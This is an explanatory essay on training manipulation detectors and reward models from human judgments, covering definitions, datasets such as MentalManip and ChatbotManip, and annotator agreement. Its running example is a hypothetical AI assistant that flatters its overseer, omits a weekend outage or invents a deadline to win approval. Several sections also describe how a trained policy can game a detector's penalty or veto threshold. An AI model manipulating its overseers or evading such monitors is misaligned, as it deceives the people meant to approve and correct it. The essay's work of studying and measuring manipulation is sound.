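# Learning to recognise manipulation: classifiers and reward models trained on human judgments

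## Why learn the concept of manipulation from examples instead of defining it?

A manipulation detector is a model that reads a text or a conversation and scores it for manipulation. Researchers build such detectors because people now take advice from AI systems, which can persuade them in ways that most people would object to. Anyone who wants to forbid these methods, or train a system not to use them, first needs a test that separates them from honest persuasion. One option is a stipulated definition, an explicit test written in advance that settles what counts as manipulation for some purpose. The alternative is to have people judge many examples and train a model to reproduce their judgments. The model may be a classifier, which outputs the probability that a text is manipulative, or a reward model, whose score developers use to train another AI system.

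Suppose a company's AI assistant has drawn up a plan to move the customer records to a new supplier, and a human overseer must approve it. The assistant's training rewarded it for getting approvals. It can argue that the new supplier costs a third less, and attach the quotes. It can flatter the overseer as one of the few managers who would grasp the plan so quickly. It can leave out that the records will be offline for a weekend. Or it can claim that the offer expires tonight, when it has no deadline. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that language models trained to maximize human approval probably do have an incentive to get it by any means, including manipulation.

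A definition should permit the argument and forbid the invented deadline, and both cases are easy because the deadline is a plain lie. Flattery and omission are harder. A compliment may be sincere and beside the point, or it may be the reason the overseer stops reading. Every summary omits something, and an omission seems manipulative only if the missing fact would have mattered to the overseer, and perhaps only if the assistant left it out for that reason. A ban on falsehoods would not settle these cases because, as Carroll and colleagues note, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes that really happened. The wording does not settle them either. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation.

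### Definitions and their counterexamples

People can usually recognise manipulation without a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with a man called Irving who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to give her. He can charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. Readers recognise these tactics as what people call manipulation, and several have everyday names, such as "gaslighting" and "emotional blackmail". People agree less about some other cases. If Tonya was planning something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation. The ordinary concept of manipulation is what competent speakers mean by the word when they judge cases like these without a definition. It is vague,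 and philosophers have repeatedly tried to find a definition that fits it.

One long-standing proposal is that manipulation bypasses the target's rational deliberation. Read strictly, this covers hypnosis, or subliminal advertising as films portray it, where behaviour changes without any input from reasoning. But an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that it then covers none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya keeps deliberating throughout. It also misses the invented deadline, because the overseer reasons well from a false premise. A looser reading, which counts any appeal to emotion or mental habit, covers too much. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, cite graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which work on the emotions but which many people would hesitate to call manipulative. Klenk adds the example of testimony, since we mostly accept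 a credible person's word without conscious reasoning, and that is seldom manipulation.

In a popular variant, the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. Nagging and guilt trips are obvious counterexamples, because the target usually notices them. Klenk gives the example of the "roach motel", a service that customers can join quickly but can leave only through a long and tiring procedure. Customers know exactly what the company is doing to them, but it still works. Similarly, the overseer may recognise flattery and still view the plan more favourably because of it.

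The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make the target violate some norm of belief, desire or emotion, for instance by believing something false or fearing something harmless. This definition covers the invented deadline, and also the omitted weekend if the assistant left it out to give the overseer too favourable a picture. It fits charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail less well, since someone who gives in to a friend's threat to sulk may have understood the situation correctly and made no mistake. The definition is also hard to apply to AI systems because, as Klenk stresses, trickery requires an intention to trick, and it is doubtful whether an AI system has intentions of that sort. If a website owner lets software test page designs and install whichever sells most, the resulting page can be manipulative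 without anyone having intended it.

Noggle also discusses a third account, on which manipulation means pressuring someone by penalising them for refusing. This account covers the sulking friend but not the omission, because an assistant that keeps quiet about a weekend offline isn't penalising anyone for saying no.

Kenton and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, responded by joining the three accounts with an "or". On their definition, a language agent (an AI system that acts only by producing text) communicates manipulatively if a person registers something from it and then responds in a way that benefits the agent, where the response results from at least one of the following:

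- the person's rational deliberation has been bypassed;
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person is under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not doing what it says.

Their definition does not require intent. They determine "benefit" from the objective that developers trained the agent on, so the definition covers influence that training encourages and excludes random errors. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the objective alone is enough, since a model can also learn to manipulate by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

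The combined definition can cover all three suspect tactics in the assistant's repertoire, but it also covers the smoking pictures, a story that plays on the emotions, and a joke that briefly plants a false belief. Kenton and colleagues concede that it may be "too wide-ranging" but defend the breadth on grounds of safety, because they would rather know about every such behaviour, including those that benefit the person. Klenk objects that a list joined by "or" has the false positives of every item on it, and that different items call for different remedies, since a disclaimer that exposes a hidden influence may do nothing about pressure. The definition also depends heavily on the word "faulty". Deciding whether the overseer's pleasure at a compliment is a faulty mental state is very nearly the question that the definition was supposed to answer.

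Google DeepMind's more recent definition is narrower and was needed for a measurement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 participants in which a language model argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. In some conditions, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics. The paper defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", whether by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, in contrast, has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny. Under this definition, manipulation is wrong because of the process it uses, so an attempt counts as manipulation even when it fails.

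The European Union's AI Act uses a different test. Akbulut and colleagues note that its Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. If the overseer dismisses the invented deadline, the assistant has still done something manipulative by DeepMind's test but has probably broken no rule in the Act. DeepMind's wording also has gaps. It doesn't clearly cover an open threat to ask again every ten minutes, which misrepresents nothing and exploits no obvious bias. The word "deliberately" suits an experiment in which researchers wrote the model's instructions, but it is much less suited to a system that flatters because flattery happened to earn approval during training.

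Researchers keep proposing new definitions of manipulation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. This definition would exclude an assistant that openly said it wanted a plan approved and then flattered the user, even though their own warning interface flags flattery as a manipulative tactic.

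Carroll and colleagues explain some of the divergence by sorting the possible definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. If a definition leaves out intent, a system that uses a harmful trick once, by chance, counts as a manipulator, but including intent means having to measure it, and there is no agreed way to do that. Including harm means deciding which changes of mind are bad. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations through people's inertia, and observers disagree over whether this is a harm. Carroll and colleagues find no consensus definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia records a significant minority view that manipulation is too varied to define in the traditional way.

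A definition can be useful even if it misses some cases. Klenk separates the question of what manipulation is, as a folk concept, from the question of what designers should take it to be, and ease of use may be a legitimate consideration in the second. DeepMind's definition let its researchers count manipulative cues in conversations, which they could not have done with the ordinary concept alone. The missed cases matter much more once a system is trained to get as much as it can without breaking a rule based on the definition.

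### How a rule gets gamed

The best-known account of what then goes wrong comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, remarked that an observed statistical regularity is liable to break down once policymakers use it for control. In the standard example, described in *Goodhart's Law or duck shoving* (2025), the authorities tried to control inflation through a measure of the money in circulation. Banks then created and used new instruments that the measure did not count, and it stopped being useful for policy. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the original regularity may have been entirely genuine. It depended on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and those can change. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply the name to metrics in general. A metric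 helps to improve a system up to some point, after which further optimization is useless or harmful. For example, compliments per message might be a decent sign of manipulation among human salespeople, but an assistant penalised for compliments may learn to manipulate without them.

In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article last edited in 2016, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that for most goals we might try to formalize or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme of the space of possible solutions, far from the examples anyone had in mind. He uses the example of Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that an unlimited optimizer would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The machine need not be perverse to do this. If the score rises with the number of smiles and nothing fixes their size, making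 each smile as small as possible gives the highest score. *Edge instantiation* credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that when some features of a solution are maximized, the unconstrained features tend to go to extreme values. An assistant that must state every drawback truthfully, but is otherwise free to maximize approvals, might put the lost weekend on page 71 of a ninety-page annex, because the rule doesn't cover how prominent the disclosure must be.

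The third idea explains why patching the rule may not work. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI with the goal of human happiness that starts planning to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise giving heroin, and the AI switches to cocaine. They penalise the known drugs, and it sets out to research a new one. They forbid it to drug people by force, and after some further rounds it plans an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. In symbols, the AI's preferences *U*ᵢ lead to a best available option *X*ᵢ that the humans dislike, so they add a penalty *P*ᵢ, which gives new preferences *U*ᵢ₊₁. The AI seems to behave well until it can consider more options. Its new best option *X*ᵢ₊₁ then closely resembles *X*ᵢ, changed just enough to avoid the penalty.

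Arbital gives three conditions under which forbidding one behaviour leads a system to a close substitute. The system must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, the options must be too many and varied for anyone to list the forbidden one's neighbours, and the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value. Conversation between an assistant and an overseer plainly meets the second condition, while noughts and crosses fails it because one can check every square. If the designers forbid invented deadlines, the assistant can still mention a real one that has no bearing on the decision, such as the Friday expiry of a supplier's price list when next week's list has the same prices. Choosing the behaviour that gains most while just escaping a prohibition is called edge-gaming, and people do it too, as the history of tax law shows.

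### The proposal to learn the boundary

If written tests misclassify cases and encourage behaviour that stays just inside their limits, a machine might instead learn the ordinary concept from labelled cases. Kenton and colleagues briefly suggested in 2021 that learning from human preferences might offer a way to penalise manipulative language, provided that the people judging it are not themselves manipulated. They proposed using judges other than the person in the conversation. Klenk doubts that a text classifier for manipulation, modelled on existing classifiers for hate speech, would be reliable. Whether a sentence is manipulative depends on motive and context, and he sees no inherent connection between manipulation and the words on the page. Datasets and classifiers for manipulative dialogue nevertheless already exist, and Smith and colleagues cite some of them.

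One hope is that a model trained on examples will recognise tactics that nobody thought to list. No one's list includes sending an approval request at ten at night, when the overseer is tired, yet most people would see what was wrong with it as soon as they heard of it. A model that had learned from enough human judgments might recognise it too. The other hope is that a learned boundary will have no loopholes in its wording. A capable system can satisfy the letter of a definition that relies on words like "hidden" or "deliberately" and still manipulate someone, whereas a trained detector stores its boundary in numerical parameters and has no wording to exploit.

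The second hope is shakier, because a system can game the edges of a rule without reading it. In Yudkowsky's account, the system picks the extreme solution because it scores highest. A system that receives a detector's score during training can learn by trial and error which manipulation the detector scores low, without representing the rule. Yudkowsky's own example supports this, since an AI could have learned Hibbard's goal from pictures of smiling people.

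Arbital disputes the first hope, arguing that a single human word often stands for something enormously complicated. The word "poisonous", for example, covers a very irregular region of possible molecules, and a set of examples labelled by humans would probably leave much of such a region uncovered. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher replying in the comments, agreed that maximizing a goal minus an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed", but concluded that anyone who wants something that cannot be explicitly defined has to build a system that does not maximize an explicit definition. A learned detector might be a step in that direction, or it might be another ad hoc penalty that is harder to interpret. Both wrote about hypothetical agents, and argument alone will not settle the question. The answer depends on whether the detector still agrees with human judgment about texts that another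 system has learned to write in order to pass it.

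## How do human judgments become a detector and a training signal?

A detector learns what counts as manipulation from labelled examples, so its judgments depend on where the examples came from, who labelled them and what instructions the labellers had. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes all three for a set of 4,000 film dialogues that later researchers have reused.

### From film scripts to labels

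Wang and colleagues wanted whole conversations, because manipulation often depends on context, and preferred text written by people to text generated by language models. They started from the Cornell Movie Dialogs Corpus, which contains 220,579 exchanges from 617 film scripts, and replaced the characters' names with "Person1" and "Person2". Manipulation is rare in this corpus, so annotators given a random sample would have spent most of their time on conversations without any. The researchers therefore selected candidates in two ways.

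One method matched dialogues against a list of 175 key phrases, such as "you are too sensitive" and "know your place", condensed from web pages about what manipulative people say. A dialogue matched if one of its sentences contained enough of the words in a phrase. Phrases of up to four words required all of them, and phrases of more than ten required 70%. This produced 1,406 dialogues.

The other way began by asking GPT-4 Turbo whether each dialogue in the corpus was manipulative. It flagged far too many. The researchers checked 1,378 of the flagged dialogues by hand and judged only 464, about a third, to be manipulative. They then trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on these 1,378 judgments to separate the correct flags from the false alarms, and ran it on everything GPT-4 Turbo had flagged. This left 3,739 dialogues. After merging the two sets, removing duplicates and fragments,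 and rewording some passages, the researchers had 4,876 dialogues to annotate.

The selection of dialogues shaped what a detector could learn before annotation began. A dialogue reached the annotators only if it contained a stock phrase or if both GPT-4 and BERT flagged it. The approval request sent at ten at night, the earlier example of a tactic nobody had thought to list, contains no stock phrase, so annotators could label it only if both models flagged it. The innocent examples are also unusual, because at least one filter had picked out each of them. They help teach fine distinctions, but they leave out most ordinary conversation.

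The annotators were 17 college students, 14 of them women, who attended tutorials and read written instructions. Three of them judged each dialogue and answered up to four questions:

1. Does the dialogue contain elements of mental manipulation?
2. If so, which techniques does the manipulator use? (Up to three, from a list of eleven.)
3. Does the manipulation have a victim?
4. If so, which of the victim's vulnerabilities does it target? (Up to two, from a list of five.)

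The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and could highlight passages they found manipulative. A quality review reduced the set to 4,000 dialogues. Only the answers to the first question decide whether a dialogue counts as manipulative, and Wang and colleagues combined them in two ways. The consensus version keeps the 2,915 dialogues on which all three annotators agreed. The majority version keeps all 4,000 and uses the answer that at least two annotators gave. Borderline cases are therefore either dropped or labelled in the same way as unanimous ones.

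In the majority version, 2,818 dialogues, or 70%, are manipulative, a far higher proportion than in ordinary life. This may have affected the annotators as well as the models. Some annotators reported that long sessions made them oversensitive and that they began to see manipulation everywhere. Some also recognised famous films and knew things about the characters that the excerpts didn't show. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), which covers conversations among several people, annotators likewise warned that people who see too few innocent dialogues will overestimate manipulation.

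### Four kinds of detector

The most direct way to use such labels is to train a classifier. Researchers take a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text, add a final layer that outputs a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and adjust the parameters to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For one example with label *y*, where 1 means manipulative and 0 means not, the loss is

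*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

If the label is 1 and the model outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it outputs 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. This penalises confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier with this loss on conversations between simulated users and chatbots. Their annotators had rated statements such as "The AI agent was being manipulative" on a seven-point scale, and the researchers converted an average of 4 or more to a 1 and anything lower to a 0. Averages of 4 and 7 therefore gave the classifier the same target. Its output estimates how likely a conversation of this sort is to be labelled 1, not how manipulative the conversation is or how much harm it would do.

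Some of the training signal may come from a language model rather than from people. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had a large language model write new dialogues, each by recombining two existing ones with the same label. The model also wrote explanations of the verdicts, and smaller models learned to reproduce those explanations. Three human evaluators checked 200 of the new dialogues, and for 186 of them at least two evaluators thought the inherited label was still right. Training on the other 14 would have taught the detector labels that most of the evaluators rejected.

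A reward model can learn from comparisons instead. Annotators may find it hard to say whether a compliment amounts to manipulation and still be sure that it is more manipulative than a price list. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) gives an example of the format, with annotators marking which response is the most manipulative and which the least. In that case the answers served to check an LLM judge, but developers can train a reward model on answers of the same kind. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. The reward model gives each text a score *s*, and the probability that people will call text A more manipulative than text B is

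*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*(B) − *s*(A))).

Suppose A is the message telling the overseer that the supplier's offer expires tonight, and B is the message with the quotes attached. An untrained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people will pick A is 0.69. An annotator picks A. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, which here is 0.37. Training pushes the two scores apart. If they reach 2.0 and −0.2, the difference is 2.2, the probability rises to 0.90 and the loss falls to about 0.11. If the annotator had picked B, the loss at the original scores would have been 1.17, and training would have raised B's score relative to A's.

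The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Comparisons therefore cannot show where manipulation begins. Even when both messages in a pair are honest, one will be ranked as more manipulative. A developer who needs a cut-off must get it from yes-or-no judgments.

An LLM judge needs no training on manipulation labels. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to "determine if it contains elements of mental manipulation" and answer yes or no. They gave it no definition because they wanted a question that an ordinary user might ask. In a second version, they added three labelled dialogues to the prompt as examples. Contro and colleagues gave their judges definitions of specific tactics. Human judgment still influences the verdicts through the model's training text and any examples in the prompt. Researchers can change the detector simply by rewriting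 the prompt. But if the prompt defines manipulation, the judge is applying a stipulated definition, which a boundary learned from human judgments was supposed to make unnecessary.

A probe reads a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a text. If *h* is the list from one layer, the probe computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

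where *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, the dot means multiplying the pairs and adding up the products, and *b* is a constant. Training usually fits only *w* and *b*, with the same cross-entropy loss and the same labels, and leaves the underlying model alone. This makes a probe very cheap to run. It might also pick up something that the text doesn't show. If an assistant's activations encode the fact that there is no deadline while it writes that there is one, a probe could in principle detect the mismatch. The labels, however, usually come from people who saw only the text, so training rewards the probe for predicting what readers thought of it.

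### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a detector is to evaluate a finished model. Akbulut and colleagues ran an LLM judge over the logged conversations from their public policy experiments. When they had told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% when they had given it only a covert goal. The scores did not feed back into the model, so it was not optimized against the judge. It would be if developers kept revising it, or choosing among versions of it, until the figure looked good.

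Developers can also filter training data by discarding every text that the detector scores above some threshold. The BERT filter used to build MentalManip did the reverse and kept the texts it flagged. Filtering texts that people have already written puts no optimization pressure on the detector, because those texts cannot adapt to it. However, any manipulation left in the data is the kind that the detector misses, and a model trained on the data can imitate it. If developers repeatedly train an AI system on those of its own outputs that pass the filter, each round favours outputs that the detector lets through, which does put the detector under optimization pressure.

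A penalty applies the pressure directly. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the AI system in training) produces an output, receives a reward *r*, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earned a high one. Developers can subtract the detector's probability, multiplied by a weight λ:

*r*′ = *r* − λ*p*.

Suppose the assistant's reward is the overseer's estimated chance of approving the plan, minus λ times *p*, the detector's probability that the message is manipulative. A flattering message has a 0.90 chance of approval and a *p* of 0.60, while a plain argument has 0.70 and 0.05. With λ at 0.2, flattery scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.69. With λ at 0.5, the plain argument scores higher, by 0.675 to 0.60. The two are equal when λ is about 0.36, so the right weight depends on how much approval the manipulation gains. A third message, which leaves out the weekend offline, has a 0.85 chance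 of approval, and the detector misses the omission and gives it a *p* of only 0.10. With λ at 0.5 it scores 0.80, more than either of the others. The developers would have to raise λ above 3 for the plain argument to beat it, and at that weight even a small false alarm would wipe out a good message's reward. Training reinforces whatever lowers *p* without losing much approval, which may be honesty or may be manipulation that the detector scores low.

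A veto blocks any output whose probability of manipulation is above a threshold, say 0.5. If it is only a final check on a system that has finished training, it puts no training pressure on the detector. Many systems, however, write several drafts and send the best one that passes, which already selects for drafts that get past the detector. If developers apply the veto during training and give blocked outputs no reward, the pressure is as direct as with a penalty. A penalty reduces the reward with every increase in probability. Under a veto, a message at 0.49 keeps its full reward while one at 0.51 gets none, so the policy gains most from manipulation that stays just under the threshold.

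### The definition in the annotation guide

A trained detector may contain no written definition of manipulation, but the people who labelled its examples usually had written instructions. Wang and colleagues define mental manipulation as using language to "influence, alter, or control" a person's psychological state or perception "for the manipulator's benefit". The last condition, which resembles one in the definition from Kenton and colleagues, excludes the case of a man who makes his brother feel guilty to get him to see a doctor and gains nothing himself. The definition is otherwise extremely broad. It could cover the assistant's honest case for a cheaper supplier, which influences the overseer's perception and wins the approval that the assistant's training rewarded.

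Their list of techniques, which they developed from George Simon's book about manipulative people, further defines what counts as manipulation. One item, "Persuasion or Seduction", covers charm, emotional appeals and even logical reasoning if the manipulator uses them to make others lower their defences. Annotators chose techniques only after answering yes to the first question, but someone who has worked through a few hundred dialogues knows the list, and this probably influences their answer to the first question.

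The annotation guideline for ReaMent, Gao and colleagues' dataset of 5,000 dialogues from web videos, repeats MentalManip's definition of manipulation almost word for word and tells annotators to base their decisions on it. Applicants also had to agree with MentalManip's consensus labels on at least 85 of 100 test dialogues, and twelve people qualified. The test screens out careless workers, but also careful ones who use the word "manipulation" differently from the students who labelled MentalManip. Gao and colleagues also reused MentalManip's key phrases to find candidate dialogues, though they added a random selection of dialogues that nothing had flagged. A detector that does well on both datasets has therefore been tested twice on much the same idea of manipulation.

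Akbulut and colleagues gave their judge a list. After consulting experts, they chose eight cues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- othering and maligning;
- doubt in one's environment;
- doubt in one's own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

The invented deadline is a clear case of false urgency. Flattery and the omitted weekend aren't on the list, so a judge that kept strictly to it would flag neither. The cue definitions still require ordinary judgment. An appeal to fear must stir up "excessive" negative emotion and scapegoating must lay blame "unfairly", so anyone applying them must already have some sense of what is excessive or fair.

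An annotator's own judgment sometimes conflicts with the definition they are given. In *SELF-PERCEPT*, annotators reported dialogues that technically fitted the definition of rationalization, one of the tactics on their list, although the tone seemed sincere. Whether an annotator labels such a dialogue as rationalization depends on whether they follow the definition or their own impression, and the finished label does not record which they followed. The instructions in *But what is your honest answer?* influence the labels in another way. They explain manipulation by asking which response is more biased, dishonest and less objective, but a guilt trip based on a promise that someone really made is not obviously any of these.

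Without an annotation guide, researchers can't tell whether two annotators disagree because one misread the dialogue or because they understand "manipulation" differently. A guide makes the labels easier to interpret, but it also means the detector partly learns a definition the researchers chose.

### Learning the ordinary concept itself

A detector of the ordinary concept of manipulation would need labels from competent speakers who were given no definition or list of tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* describes studies that examine how laypeople understand a concept by asking for their judgments about short stories. Researchers could tell people about the assistant and the overseer and change one fact at a time. In one version, the assistant leaves out the lost weekend because it doesn't know that anyone works weekends. In another, it leaves out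 the weekend just after reading a message saying that the weekend shift depends on the records. If people call only the second omission manipulation and the detector does the same, the detector has learned something about the concept that it could not have learned from vocabulary.

Existing datasets make such a test difficult because their annotators see so little context. Dialogues average 6.5 utterances in MentalManip and about 80 words in ReaMent. An annotator can't tell from 80 words whether a deadline is invented or what the speaker chose to leave out. Kenton and colleagues noted that some examples need wider context to judge, and omission is an extreme case because the evidence for it is missing from the transcript.

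Even with good labels, a detector can match them for the wrong reasons. If film characters swear more when they manipulate, for example, profanity will predict the label. One check would be to remove every example of one tactic from the training data, such as doing someone a small favour to create a debt, and then see whether the detector flags that tactic as people do. This would test whether a learned detector can, as hoped, recognise tactics that nobody listed.

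Klenk calls for more research on the folk concept of manipulation, including which theory comes closest to it and whether personal or situational factors make people's judgments less reliable. He also raises the possibility that users might consider covertly influencing them, or trying to induce mistakes in them, legitimate persuasion. A detector that had learned their concept perfectly would then not flag that influence. A developer who found this unacceptable would need to specify a different concept of manipulation.

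Among the datasets described here, ChatbotManip comes closest to what is needed. Contro and colleagues define seven tactics, such as peer pressure and gaslighting, taken from Noggle's discussion of manipulation. But they don't define the general statement that the AI agent was being manipulative, so annotators had to decide for themselves what it meant. The annotators applied this statement to 75% of the conversations in which the researchers had asked a language model only to be persuasive, and to 10% of those in which the researchers had asked the model to be helpful. So the annotators were not simply detecting an instruction to manipulate.

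These seven annotators had some training, though. To get the job they had to match every tactic to its definition without a mistake, and they rated each conversation for all seven tactics as well as for manipulation in general. MentalManip's first question is just as direct, but it came after tutorials and written instructions. For a cleaner and fairly cheap experiment, researchers could show the 553 conversations in ChatbotManip to people who had passed no test on definitions, and ask them only whether the AI agent was being manipulative. If the new ratings matched the old ones, the training in definitions had made little difference; otherwise, detectors trained on the old ratings have learned partly from the definitions.

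## How far do people agree about what counts as manipulation?

Two annotators judging the same film dialogue in the MentalManip dataset agree about 82% of the time on whether it contains manipulation. On 1,085 of the 4,000 dialogues, or 27%, one of the three annotators disagreed with the other two. What a detector trained on these labels should learn from the disputed dialogues depends on why the annotators disagreed.

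The 82% figure overstates how much people agree. Most of the dialogues are manipulative, so two people who said yes most of the time without reading anything would agree fairly often. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

### Kappa, worked through

The version for more than two annotators is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

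*P* is the share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over all examples. *P*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance if annotators said yes and no in the same overall proportions but ignored the text. Kappa is therefore the annotators' improvement on chance agreement, as a fraction of the largest improvement possible.

Three annotators form three pairs. If they are unanimous, all three pairs agree, and if they split 2-1, only one pair does. Wang and colleagues had 2,915 unanimous dialogues and 1,085 split ones, so

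*P* = (2,915 + 1,085 × ⅓) / 4,000 ≈ 0.82.

About 70% of the final labels are "manipulative", so chance agreement is roughly 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58. Kappa is then about (0.82 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.57.

This is an approximation, because the final labels don't show dissenting votes. Comparing the unanimous version of the dataset with the full one recovers those votes. All three annotators said yes to 2,016 dialogues and no to 899, while 802 dialogues split 2-1 for yes and 283 split 2-1 for no. So 66% of the votes were yes, chance agreement falls to 0.55, and kappa is 0.596, exactly the published figure. The match suggests that Wang and colleagues calculated kappa on the 4,000 dialogues they kept after their quality review, not on all 4,876 prepared for annotation. If the review removed dialogues that people found hard to judge, agreement on the original set was lower.

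Kappa also depends on how common manipulation is in the sample. If annotators still agreed 82% of the time but only 10% of their votes were yes, chance agreement would also be 82% and kappa would be zero. All the datasets here contain far more manipulation than ordinary conversation does, so their kappas are a poor guide to how well people would agree about everyday messages.

### Agreement in four datasets

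| Dataset | Material | Annotators per example | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | 4,000 film dialogues | 3 | Manipulative or not | Fleiss' kappa 0.596 |
| ReaMent | 5,000 dialogues from web videos | 3 | Manipulative or not | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
| ChatbotManip | 100 simulated chatbot conversations | 3 | Whether the AI agent was being manipulative | Krippendorff's alpha 0.61, Gwet's AC1 0.80 |
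| MultiManip | 220 reality-show dialogues | 5 | Which of eleven tactics, or none | Fleiss' kappa 0.429 |

A kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is commonly classed as moderate agreement. Wang and colleagues had expected about this level because they consider judgments of manipulation very subjective.

ReaMent's annotators agreed less than MentalManip's, although Gao and colleagues had given them a definition and admitted only people who did well on a test. The annotators split on 1,645 of the 5,000 dialogues, or 33%, possibly because real speech is harder to judge. People on web videos hesitate, interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, whereas screenwriters often make a character's motives plain. The 5,000 dialogues are what remained of 9,401 candidates after Gao and colleagues removed low-quality labels, so 33% may again understate the disagreement.

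Contro and colleagues measured agreement on 100 of their ChatbotManip conversations using Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1. Alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa when the answers are yes or no and nobody skips a question. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, so it doesn't fall sharply when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They favoured AC1 because most of their conversations came from prompts that asked for manipulation. MentalManip's votes would give an AC1 of about 0.67, compared with 0.80 for ChatbotManip, even though MentalManip's kappa and ChatbotManip's alpha are nearly equal. People may find chatbot manipulation easier to judge when a researcher has told the model to use a particular tactic, because the model tends to make the tactic obvious.

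*SELF-PERCEPT*, the paper that introduced MultiManip, reports a kappa of 0.429, which isn't comparable with the other figures because it covers twelve labels, one for each tactic and one for no manipulation. If two annotators both thought a speaker was manipulative, but one chose "denial" and the other "evasion", they would count as disagreeing.

### Which tactics people find hard

Annotators who agree that a dialogue is manipulative often disagree about which technique it uses. Wang and colleagues recorded a technique only if at least two annotators had chosen it. In 268 (13%) of the 2,016 dialogues that all three annotators called manipulative, no technique met that condition. When only two of the three called a dialogue manipulative, those two shared a technique only about half the time. Part of this drop is expected, since two people have fewer chances of a match than three. Even so,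 many of these majority labels come from two people who didn't choose the same technique.

In ChatbotManip, agreement on each of the seven tactics was lower than on manipulation in general, though peer pressure came close, with an alpha of 0.59. The lowest alphas were for negging (0.17), which means making people feel bad about themselves and implying that they can fix this by complying, and for guilt-tripping (0.23). Guilt-tripping also had one of the two lowest AC1 scores (0.36), along with gaslighting (0.24). The exact ranking is not very reliable. On yes-or-no answers, AC1 cannot be noticeably lower than alpha, but for gaslighting it is 0.24 against 0.38, so Contro and colleagues probably calculated at least one of the two from the original seven-point ratings.

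Gaslighting is an odd case because annotators reported it so often. They found it in 92% of conversations where the model had been told to use it, the highest rate for any tactic, and in 56% of those where the model had been told only to be persuasive. Their definition of gaslighting was causing the target to doubt their own judgment and so rely more on the manipulator's advice. Any adviser who corrects a customer's mistake does this a little, and annotators probably disagreed about how much of it counted as gaslighting.

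*SELF-PERCEPT* reports the average number of annotators, out of five, who agreed on each tactic. Agreement was highest for displays of anger (2.77) and persuasion or seduction (2.60), and lowest for denial (1.90), accusation (1.80) and feigning innocence (1.78). The tactic with the most votes became the final label, even without a majority, so the typical dialogue labelled "feigning innocence" got that label from only two of the five annotators. Each tactic's average covers only about ten dialogues. Agreement was higher for dialogues labelled non-manipulative, but still only about three annotators in five.

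The annotators' impressions of which tactics were hard to detect don't match these numbers well, so asking them is evidently not a substitute for comparing their answers. They said anger was particularly hard to detect in a transcript, because people convey it with the voice, yet they agreed on it more than on any other tactic. Intimidation was supposedly hard because a veiled threat can resemble a reasoned justification, but its score of 2.30 is in the middle of the range. The paper is also inconsistent about feigning innocence, which it lists among the challenging tactics in one place and among the easier ones in another.

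### Why annotators disagree

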